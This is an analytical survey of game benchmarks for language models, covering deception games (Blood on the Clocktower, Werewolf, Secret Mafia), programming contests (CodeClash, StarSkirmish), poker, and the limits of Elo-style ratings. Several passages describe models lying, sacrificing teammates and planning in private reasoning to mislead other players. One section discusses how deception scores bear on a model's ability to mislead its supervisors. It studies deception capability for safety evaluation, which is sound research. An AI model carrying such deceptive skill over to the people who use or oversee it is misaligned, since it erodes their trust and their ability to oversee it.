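Blood on the Clocktower is a more complicated relative of Werewolf in which every player has a special power. The evil players know each other, and one of them is the Demon, who kills someone each night. The good players win if they execute the Demon, but some of the information their powers give them may be false.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 having language models play the game. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) ranks the models using 386 games in which copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 92% of games.

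In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. One of its teammates had a power that would keep working after he died, so he privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed him. A good player then used a power to look up the dead player's role and truthfully announced that he had been evil. As with Sara, a good player's true statement helped the other side, because it made the Demon the most trusted player at the table. Evil went on to win.

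Patel writes that the games also show the limits of current models in strategy and reasoning over long horizons. The plays he describes are highlights from hundreds of games, so we can't tell from them how often similar schemes failed.

A gap of 430 points is too large to be due to luck, but smaller gaps in a ranking of this size could be. On Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, each match consists of mirrored games between two models, and after about 30 matches a rating still has a margin of error of about 100 points either way. If two ratings each have an independent error of that size, the difference between them has a margin of about 140, so neighbouring models on such a list could easily be in the wrong order. The eight players in a game also share a single result, so they don't count as eight independent observations.

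Results for each side rest on even fewer games, though they may be the most interesting. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language account of Patel's results, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed almost equally well when playing evil. OpenAI's lead came from playing good, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. On Clocktower Radio, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost identical ratings, 1747 and 1743, but Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good and 58% as evil.

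When each team uses a single model, it is clear which model won, but cooperation is also easier because copies of a model are likely to interpret a hint the same way. Similarly, the Diplomacy programs cooperated best with programs that had learned the same conventions. Game Arena's Werewolf teams mix different models, so each player has to communicate with other models.

### The MindGames competition

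MindGames, a competition held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, was open to anyone who wanted to build a game-playing agent. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report by its organisers and participants, covers 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games. There were four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops between three battlefields.
- The three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a round of messages before each decision.
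- Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and a partner has to guess which words on the board it refers to.
- Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf.

One division limited agents to open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model.

Mistakes in following the rules decided many games. In the final stage, half of the Secret Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move or an attempt to protect a player who was already dead. So did 39% of Codenames games, always because of an illegal clue, and 8.5% of Colonel Blotto games. The prisoner's dilemma had none, probably because it has only two actions and a default for anything else. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the ranking in Secret Mafia, the game meant to test sustained deception, may reflect how well agents survived other players' errors as much as how well they played.

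The teams' own experiments are more informative about what makes these games hard. One team added a component to its model for remembering events and drawing deductions, and the win rate fell from 25% to 17%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games. The component's notes about other players apparently helped only once the model had learned to use them.

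Another team raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as the mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. The side that knows the truth seems much easier to play than the side that has to work it out. Several teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing the mafia, which *MINDGAMES* attributes to training that rewards truthfulness. If models can win most of their mafia games while avoiding explicit lies, the villagers must have been easy to beat, and a high win rate as the mafia is weak evidence of skill at deception.

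### Reasoning about minds or following scripts

A model that wins these games may be working out what each player believes and how a statement would change those beliefs. It may also have learned moves from human players and be fluent enough to use them convincingly.

Models may play these games from learned scripts, since people have written a great deal about Werewolf and Mafia, and giving up a teammate to gain trust is standard advice. In an earlier Werewolf tournament, described in Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, seven models played ten matches against each of the others. The news site The Decoder reported that one werewolf sacrificed its partner to look more trustworthy. The researchers called this spontaneous because nobody had programmed it, but a model could have learned it from its training data. Style also matters, and one MindGames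 team had its agent choose a tone, such as aggressive, withdrawn or contrarian, based on the state of the game. Good writing might therefore hide bad reasoning, as Duan and colleagues feared.

Other plays are harder to explain as recipes. In another of Patel's games, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The good team had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player had a power that would make her the new Demon if the old one died. She noted in her private reasoning that the others would have no way to know this. The good team also had a player called the Saint, whose execution would immediately lose them the game. The evil player joined the call to execute the Demon and proposed executing the Saint next if the game did not end. The good players would take the continuing game as a sign that they had killed an innocent player and that the Saint had misled them. The Saint,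 sure that the Demon's execution would end the game, agreed.

To make this plan, the model had to combine the powers of two roles and predict what players who didn't know about one of the roles would conclude from a future event. It may have seen similar plans before, but it still had to recognise that this one fitted the situation. The plan is evidence that the model reasoned about other players' beliefs, though it comes from only one hand-picked game.

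Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each of the study's ten games calls for "social and mental-state reasoning", among other skills. These ratings describe what good play seems to need, but a model could win without using those skills.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could put a model in Sara's position and change only whether Wanda has already claimed to be the Seer. A model that follows the recipe "reveal what you know when the vote is decisive" would make the same announcement in both cases, while one that considers the Villagers' beliefs would first have to address Wanda's claim or find another reason to accuse Will. This resembles the bargaining test described earlier, in which only the opponent's payoffs change.

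### What deception scores mean for safety

Safety researchers want to know whether a model could mislead the people who use or supervise it, but testing this in real life could do harm. Kelly presents Werewolf as a safe place to test how well a model deceives others and detects manipulation. Researchers also know every player's true role in a game, so they can tell exactly which claims about roles were false.

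A high score on the deceiving side shows that a model can keep a false story consistent under questioning, coordinate it with others in private, and adapt it as new information comes out. A developer would want to know about these abilities before setting several copies of a model to work together. But the score doesn't show that the model would use these abilities outside the game. All the players have agreed to a game that involves lying, and Game Arena instructs each model to put its team's victory ahead of its own survival.

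Low scores are also ambiguous, because the MindGames models that avoided lying may have been unable to lie or merely unwilling. If they were unwilling, someone might still be able to get them to lie by training or prompting them differently. Making a model more honest might worsen its werewolf results, but that would not be a good reason to undo the change.

Skill on the good side is more welcome, because an assistant that is hard to fool is useful against fraud and manipulation. However, detecting a misleading story and inventing one both depend on working out what a listener will believe, so training a model to detect deception may also make it better at deceiving. A combined rating would rise whichever skill improved, so the separate results for good and evil are more useful to a safety researcher than the overall ranking.

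## Programming tasks with an opponent added

Werewolf has so little in common with a programming benchmark that a model could do well on one and badly on the other for many reasons. A closer comparison keeps the programming and changes only the grading. The model writes a bot, a program that plays a game on its own, and is graded on the bot's results against other bots instead of on hidden tests.

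### What a rival changes

In RoboCode, a programming game, each bot drives a tank. Bullets take time to arrive, so a tank has to aim at where its target will be. Suppose a model writes aiming code that assumes the target will keep its current speed and direction. A unit test could check the code with a tank that moves in a straight line, and code that passes once will keep passing. The same code also wins against a rival that drives in straight lines. But if the rival's author reads the match record and makes the tank zigzag, the code starts to miss, even though it hasn't changed and still passes the test.

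Each edit to the rival program can change the best response. The rules, the programming language and the definition of a win stay the same, and much of the work is the same whatever the rival does. For example, a tank that drives into walls loses to almost any rival, and fixing this fault is ordinary programming.

An opponent whose code never changes works like a very elaborate set of tests. Even when opponents do change, a programmer may not need to pay much attention to any particular one. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of one simulated computer. The model first evolved a program to beat a starting program, then in each round evolved a new one to beat the earlier ones. Over time, the programs converged on a single general-purpose behaviour. When one way of playing does well against most opponents,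 a programmer can find it by testing against many of them, without predicting what any one of them will do next.

### CodeClash

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight language models competed in pairs in six programming games, called arenas. Each tournament has 15 rounds. In the edit phase of a round, both models revise their own code, using up to 30 turns at a command line. They start with a simple working bot, the game's documentation and the software for running practice matches. In the competition phase, the two bots play each other, usually 1,000 times, and the bot with the better overall score wins the round. If only one bot runs, it wins.

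Before the next edit phase, each model receives full records of these matches, but it can't see the rival's code. It also has no memory of earlier rounds, so it loses whatever it learned about the rival unless it wrote that down in a file.

Eight models make 28 pairs, and each pair played 10 tournaments in every arena, for 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds in total. The table gives the models' ratings overall and in three of the arenas. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model.

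| Model | Overall | Core War | Halite | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 824 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 784 | 945 |

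Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small overall lead, but its performance varies widely between arenas. Judging by the ratings, it would win about 93% of Core War tournaments against GPT-5 but lose about 88% of poker tournaments to it. GPT-5 mini came last in Core War and second in poker. General skill at predicting opponents should help in every arena, so these differences suggest that much of the score depends on knowing the particular game or its programming language. Core War bots use Redcode, an unusual low-level language, whereas poker bots use Python.

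Yang and colleagues also had programs from six models compete together in Core War. The ranking hardly changed, but the winner differed from the previous round's 48% of the time, compared with 18% when only two models played.

### Winning after a loss

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. o3 won 65% of its rounds and 26% of those after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't reconsider a failing strategy or adapt to an opponent.

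The same pattern can arise even if a model has no trouble recovering from a loss. Suppose a model's chance of winning a round never changes during a tournament. In seven tournaments out of ten, the rival is weak or the arena suits the model, so its chance is 95%. In the other three, it is 15%. The model then wins 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 71% of its rounds, the same as Claude. But 88% of its losses come from the three bad tournaments, so it wins only about 25% of the rounds that follow a loss. After five losses in a row, it is almost certainly in a bad tournament, and its chance of winning the next round is about 15%.

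The real tournaments were similarly lopsided, with one side often winning nearly every round. A low comeback rate may therefore mean only that the model was losing to a stronger program. A model that adapted well should narrow the gap over 15 rounds, but its rival is also editing its program, and if both improve equally, the gap does not change.

Changes in the code don't establish whether models adapt to their opponents either. In BattleSnake, an arena based on the old game Snake, Yang and colleagues compared the programs that one model wrote in ten separate tournaments against the same rival. The programs grew less alike with every round. Yang and colleagues link this partly to adapting to the opponent's play, but repeated editing would make the programs diverge anyway, and which rival the model faced had little effect on how similar they were.

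### Reading the rival's code

A more direct test let GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read their opponent's code from the previous round. The test used Core War according to the paper's main text, but Halite, a game about gathering resources and territory, according to an appendix. Halite fits the results better, because GPT-5 finished ahead of Claude in this test even though Claude easily beat GPT-5 in Core War.

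| Model | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Rounds won | Change from hidden code, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 |

The changes in win rate may be due to chance. Each model played only 20 of these tournaments, so a single one that flips from 15 wins to 15 losses changes its win rate by 5 points. The difference in how often the models read their rivals' code is far too large to be chance. Claude read its rival's code in nearly every round with no visible benefit, while GPT-5 won despite rarely doing so.

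In the betting games described earlier, models did gain when the prompt described the opponent's strategy in words, and that strategy stayed the same. In CodeClash, the model has to work out from source code how the rival's bot will play, find a weakness, write code that exploits it, and allow for the chance that the rival has fixed it by then. Claude could have failed at any of these steps, and only the last requires it to think about what its rival will do next.

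### Bots that nobody edits

In RobotRumble, another CodeClash arena, each bot commands a team of robots on a grid. RobotRumble has a public leaderboard for human programmers. Yang and colleagues ran ten tournaments between Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in that arena, and gigachad, the highest-ranked bot with open code. Gigachad's code stayed the same throughout. Claude won none of the 150 rounds and none of the 37,500 simulated matches within them.

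This is striking evidence of a gap between the model and a good human programmer, at least in one game, but poor evidence of a gap in strategic reasoning. The opposing program stayed the same, so Claude didn't have to predict how anyone would respond to it. Claude had 15 rounds per tournament to find something that worked against that program, with records of 250 matches after each round.

CodeClash also has a ladder of human-written bots, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. Yang and colleagues ranked them by having every bot play every other. A model starts with the weakest bot's code and plays seven rounds against each opponent in turn, editing the code as it goes. To move up, it must win at least three of the seven rounds, including the last. Its score is the rank of the best bot it beat across several attempts.

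| Model | RobotRumble (58 bots) | Core War (264 bots) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 205 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 260 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether rank 1 on the ladder is the weakest or the strongest bot. It describes the ranks as running from weakest to strongest, which would mean that GPT-5 mini beat all but one of the RobotRumble bots and easily outdid Claude. But it also states that the ladder broadly agrees with the main ratings, where Claude is well ahead of the other two models. That is true only if rank 1 is the strongest bot, in which case Claude beat 16 of the 58 RobotRumble bots and GPT-5 mini beat two. This reading seems likelier, given how badly Claude did against gigachad. On either reading, none of the three models beat the strongest bot in either game.

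### Newer models

All of these models date from 2025, and the published CodeClash results do not include newer ones. The version of *CodeClash* presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, covers the same eight models and reaches the same conclusions. Oblokulov, Siddiqui and Yang (2026), in a post also titled *CodeClash*, released nine more arenas for training, including chess, bridge and a trading game. They hope competition will teach models to pursue a goal, whereas unit tests only teach them to complete a task. They leave open whether skill learned in one arena carries over to another or to ordinary programming benchmarks.

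Results for newer models have to come from other benchmarks. LLM Skirmish, from February 2026, has models write scripts for a strategy game and revise them over five rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, winning 85 of its 100 matches. Its opponents were other models, so this result doesn't measure how it would do against a good human programmer.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) makes that comparison with models from the autumn of 2026. Each model has one hour to write a bot for StarCraft, a real-time game in which players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy each other's buildings. The model starts with a bot that only mines, the code of three simple demonstration bots and some standard libraries. During the hour it can play practice games and read summaries of them. Each of the nine models does this five times, and every finished bot plays 18 games against each of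 13 opponents: the three demonstration bots and ten competitive bots by human programmers.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came next, each winning between 37% and 39% of games. GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots, about 19 out of 270. McPheeters adds that real tournaments between human-written bots have considerably harder conditions.

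The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing, so they weren't just waiting until their bots were good enough. The practice may still not explain their scores, because a model that gets a bot running quickly has more time left for everything, including practice. Claude Fable 5.1 was also an exception, scoring 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots, and with only nine models, one exception is substantial evidence against the pattern.

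The practice opponents are the same 13 bots used for scoring, which is equivalent to letting a model run a programming benchmark's hidden tests without limit. Practising against the hardest bots is sensible preparation, but it is closer to working through the hardest past exam papers than to reading an opponent. Because the opponents never change and the models' bots don't play each other, StarSkirmish v0.2 is, by the definition used here, close to a static benchmark that uses a game for grading.

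The fixed set of opponents was a deliberate choice. In September's *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), the models' bots played each other, so a model's rating depended on which others had entered. McPheeters argues that fixed opponents make scores from different generations of models easier to compare. The drawback is that a model could in principle reach 100% and stay there.

### Whether the shortfall is strategic

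Yang and colleagues describe the models' failings as limitations in strategic reasoning. They have good evidence against one alternative explanation, that the models can't use the tools. More than 85% of commands ran successfully, and after a failed command the next one usually worked. Giving three of the models a richer set of editing tools moved each by at most two places on the ladder.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review the models' work. On 100 samples that three human reviewers also judged, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 88 to 94% of the time, depending on the question. The most common fault it found was failing to learn from the match records. Models often read the first few lines of one record, which didn't show how the match ended, and then stated why they had lost. In BattleSnake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for a loss in 46% of rounds. Every model except the two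 Claude Sonnets made edits unsupported by the records or test results in more than 65% of rounds.

A model that can't read these records can't predict its rival. But the same mistake occurs in programming without an opponent, as when an engineer reads only the first lines of a server log and guesses why the server crashed. Changing code without testing it is also a mistake whether or not there is an opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about 20%.

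These faults don't explain the ranking. o3 had almost the worst-supported edits and rarely tested them, yet it finished third, close behind the leaders. It typically changed only about 51 lines a round, while the Claude Sonnets usually changed more than 400, so it may have had fewer chances to break working code.

Keeping a long project in order is also difficult, with or without an opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never reused 18 of them after the round in which it made them. o3 created fewer than five, so untidiness doesn't explain the ranking either, though it may hold models back compared with people. It remains a problem for newer models. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard for SlopCodeBench, which tests how code holds up as a project grows and involves no opponent, GPT-6 Astra solves between 16% and 69% of stages, depending on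 how strict the scoring is.

Limits on working time matter more in StarSkirmish than in CodeClash. In CodeClash, GPT-5 and o3 usually stopped after about 15 of their 30 turns, though they could have continued. StarSkirmish gives every model exactly one hour, and McPheeters notes that leading models now benefit significantly from working longer. The programmers who wrote the human bots had no such deadline, so the 7% figure partly measures how much a model can build in an hour.

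To isolate the effect of an adapting opponent, researchers could run the same contest twice. In the first, a model plays 15 rounds against a rival that keeps editing its bot. In the second, the same model starts afresh and plays 15 rounds against the final version of that bot, with no further edits. Both contests end against the same bot after the same number of rounds. If the model does much better in the second, the rival's edits made the difference. If it does equally badly in both, the problem is its programming or how it learns from results. CodeClash already includes both changing and fixed rivals, but they are different bots of very different strength.

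## What a win rate or rating measures

If McPheeters replaced the strongest human-written bots in StarSkirmish with weaker ones, GPT-6 Astra's win rate would rise without any change in how it plays. A mathematics score also depends on which problems the designers chose, but later models get the same problems. When models play each other, the opponents are whichever models have entered so far, so the test changes whenever a new one joins.

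### From wins to ratings

Ratings try to correct for the strength of the opposition. Most leaderboards for language models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player i a positive strength γᵢ and predicts that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player with strength 3 should therefore beat a player with strength 1 in three games out of four. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same strengths as R = 400 log₁₀ γ, so the formula becomes

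P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

In Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games, GPT-6 Astra rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6. That gap means odds of 10^(430/400), or about 11.9 to 1, so GPT-6 Astra should win about 92% of games between them.

Only differences between ratings affect the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. In Game Arena's chess tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0, which put Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would not change the predicted result between the two models.

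Chess federations update ratings after each game. A player with probability p of winning gains K(1 − p) points for a win and loses Kp for a loss, where K is often 32. A 92% favourite gains about 3 points by winning and loses about 29 by losing, so its rating stays level if it wins as often as predicted. Language models don't improve between games, so researchers usually fit all the results at once. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that, when every pair counts equally, the fitted ratings make each player's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. The ratings don't have to match the result of any particular pairing, and very different sets of results can produce identical ratings.

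The formula also assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If A actually beats C 80% of the time, the order of the three players is still clear, but no set of ratings fits all three results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that this is typical of real games. Large rating gaps depend heavily on the assumption that odds multiply. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 1325-point lead over DeepSeek V3.2 implies odds of about 2,000 to 1, and the 40 games that each pair played are too few to check that.

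### Players who beat each other in a circle

A worse problem arises when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A single number per player would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, although every match has a clear favourite. In general, Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results exactly only if, for any three players,

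log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0,

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. In this example each term is log(7/3), so the sum is well above zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a real case among three Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network, which judges positions, and the other using a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen, an older program. The table compares the three programs' results with the predictions of Elo ratings fitted to eight programs.

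| Match | Actual | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column shows an extension of Elo that gives each player two more numbers, x and y, and adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the rating difference between players i and j. If three equally rated players are evenly spaced in a circle around the origin of the x–y plane, each gets a bonus against one opponent and an equal penalty against the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. The extension predicts all three winners correctly, but some of that improvement comes just from having more numbers to adjust, since it uses up to 24 to fit 28 pairings.

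Cycles also make ratings depend on who else enters. Suppose two more copies of B join A, B and C, and the copies each win half their games against one another. A now has three opponents that it usually beats, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 60%, while C's falls to 40%. The fitted ratings put A about 113 points above C, which implies that A wins 66% of their games, even though C still wins 70% of them. This could easily happen on a leaderboard for language models, where one company may enter several models that play alike.

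Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, called Nash averaging, treats the results as a game between two imaginary players. Each player chooses a model and scores according to how strongly it is favoured to beat the other player's choice. The equilibrium of this game gives each model a weight, and a model's rating is its average score against that weighted mixture. In the example, A and C each get a third of the weight and the three copies of B share the remaining third, so all the models rate equally however many copies of B there are. The role-by-role ratings for Werewolf adapt the same idea. Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, but *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general method that copies can't distort either.

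How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to signal a number that identifies it. After exchanging these signals, the two strategies play out the result the designer has assigned to that pair, with one losing on purpose if necessary. Even in tic-tac-toe, such signals allow any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies.

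Nobody would play like that to win, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary players. Czarnecki and colleagues claim more broadly that games people enjoy resemble a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles. There are many cycles at middling skill and few near perfect play, where differences in style matter little. They found this shape in nine games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it among chess players grouped by rating. If language models are still in the wide part of the top, a single number may describe them less accurately than it describes experts.

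The evidence from language models so far is mixed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles among eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf. When they drew samples of 1,000 games from the same data, they found about two cycles per sample, so a cycle in a small tournament may be due to chance.

### Ten models at poker

Game Arena's poker tournament shows how much the choice of score matters. Ten models played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, and each of the 45 pairs played 20,000 hands. Both players started every hand with 200 chips, and the small and big blinds, the forced bets that open each hand, were 1 and 2 chips.

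The models played in episodes of 100 hands. Before each decision, a model received the full text of the earlier hands in the episode, including both players' private cards, even when a hand had ended with a fold. In ordinary poker, a player who folds to a bet may never learn whether it was a bluff, so the models had far more evidence about their opponents than players usually get. Their instructions were to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits.

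The models played every series of deals twice, swapping seats and cards. If one model got a pair of aces the first time, its opponent got the same aces in the replay. This removes much of the luck, but not all of it, because the two models bet differently, so the same cards lead to different pots.

The table gives each model's average winnings in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Winnings | 95% interval |
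|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

GPT-5.2 also won most of its matches against every opponent, from 57% to 76% depending on the pairing. Grok 4 came third in winnings but had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the tournament. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's high average to large margins in favourable pairings.

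A hypothetical model that wins 300 big blinds per 100 hands from one opponent and loses 7 to each of the other eight averages (300 − 56)/9 = 27.1, the same as Grok 4, despite beating only one opponent. Average winnings measure how much a model would be expected to win from a randomly chosen member of this group, while pairwise records count how many opponents it beats, regardless of margin.

Both are valid ways to score poker. The game's payoff is chips, and winning as many as possible from a weak player is a skill that equilibrium play partly gives up. But a player's winnings depend a lot on which weak players are in the group. Every chip won is lost by another player, and GPT-5 mini alone accounted for about two-thirds of the net losses. Without it, Grok 4 might well have finished below both Claude models. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise, compared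 with 35% for GPT-5.2 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.5, and this aggression worked mainly against weaker opponents.

GPT-5 mini's results don't fit a simple order of strength either. It finished last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

The tournament needed many hands because poker is a very noisy game. With 180,000 hands per model and mirrored deals, GPT-5.2's average still has a margin of error of about 7 big blinds. That margin shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. PokerBattle, an earlier contest between language models, had about 3,800 hands per model. With the same amount of luck per hand, the margin there would be nearly seven times as large, about 48 big blinds, which is more than GPT-5.2's average. For o3 and Grok 4, 180,000 hands were still too few to show which wins more.

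The averages cover whole episodes, so they don't separate adapting to an opponent from playing well from the start. A model that adapts should do better late in an episode than early on, though its opponent may be adapting too.

### One number for ten games

The models rank very differently in poker and chess. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked eighth of ten in poker but had the highest rating in chess. But the Unified Leaderboard, which Plomecka and colleagues describe, gives each model a single rating across all ten of the arena's current games. In November 2026 it covered 39 models and 147,015 episodes.

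First, each episode is scored 1 for a win, ½ for a draw or 0 for a loss. A poker episode still lasts 100 hands, but winning it by one chip now counts as much as winning it by thousands, so the large margins that lifted Grok 4 in the earlier tournament would not help. Each result is then weighted by 1 divided by the number of results in its game, so every game has the same total weight. Finally, a single Bradley–Terry model is fitted to the weighted results from all the games.

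A scheduler stops adding games for a pair of models once the results make clear which one is stronger, so closely matched pairs play most of the games. This required 62% fewer episodes than having every pair play equally often.

Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356), GPT-6 Astra (313) and GPT-5.5 (284). GPT-6 Luna came last with 78. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon means it should win about 59% of their matches. Only 11 of the 38 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking differ by more than the margin of error, so the other 27 pairs are too close to separate.

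Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes "one transitive latent strength" can summarise performance across games. This assumption can be far off, as it is for Gemini 4 Carbon. The model has no poker rating, but in the other nine games it ranks first in six, second in two and last of all 39 models in Dots and Boxes. The ratings for Dots and Boxes alone put Claude Fable 5.2 907 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which implies that Claude Fable 5.2 would win more than 99% of their games. The unified ratings instead give Gemini 4 Carbon a 60% chance of beating Claude Fable 5.2.

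The model that leads the other four board games with full information is unlikely to be the worst strategist in this one, so something more specific may have gone wrong. A reader who sees only its score of 424 wouldn't know to look for another cause.

The assumption that one number describes each model also makes ratings depend on the schedule. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back, with results drawn from the ratings for each game. The three highest-rated models came back 61 to 71 points lower, a drop about as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead. They dropped because the simulated scheduler gave them fewer games against much weaker opponents than the real one had, not because of luck. A model whose strength varies between games gets a different overall rating when its mix of opponents changes.

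New entrants can also change the ratings of existing models. GPT-5.5 led an earlier, 23-model version of the leaderboard with 311 points. Its rating fell by 27 points as the leaderboard grew to 39 models, although GPT-5.5 had not changed and the scale kept the average rating of 15 unchanged models fixed.

The order of the models is more reliable than their scores. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, and the same four models took the top four places in all but one. Those four also stayed on top when the researchers left out any one game. So the leaderboard is reasonable evidence about which models are generally strongest at this set of games, but it does not reliably predict who would win a particular match.

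### Whether games can saturate

In one respect, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues are clearly right that games resist saturation, because a rating has no maximum. If a new model beats the current leader three times out of four, it rates 191 points higher, and the next model can beat that one by the same margin. The top models on the Unified Leaderboard are also well separated, with 140 points between first and fifth place and a margin of error of about 10.

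A rating scale has no ceiling because it measures only differences between players. Ten beginners playing one another could produce the same table of ratings as ten grandmasters playing one another, and if every model improved equally at chess, the table would not change. A score of 90% on a fixed set of problems at least shows that the model can solve most of them.

Some games also have a rating ceiling. Two perfect checkers players always draw, so they get equal ratings, and no later model can rise above them. Perfect Four in a Row players who take turns going first each win half their games, so their ratings are also equal. The three best models at checkers, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are within 56 points of one another. They may be approaching perfect play or about equally far from it, and their ratings would be close in either case. Researchers could find out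 by having them play a program that follows the known solution, since a player who makes no losing mistake will always draw with it.

In poker, chips won or lost give a rough absolute standard of play. A player who folds every hand alternately posts half a big blind and a whole one, so it loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, so it would have done better by folding everything, which an Elo rating could not show.

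### Fixed points for a relative scale

Researchers can have models play a fixed opponent instead of each other. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues matched models against several levels of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, and used a published list of engine ratings to convert the results into ratings on an outside scale. Like StarSkirmish's fixed bots, this allows comparisons between models that never play each other. The conversion is less reliable for models much weaker or stronger than the levels tested. It also relies again on the assumption that odds multiply, because it treats results against a deliberately weakened engine as evidence of how a model would do against any opponent.

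Stockfish can also evaluate individual positions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues converted these evaluations into winning chances and found that the models were roughly equal in the opening and that the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. The final result alone would not have shown when they gained their advantage.

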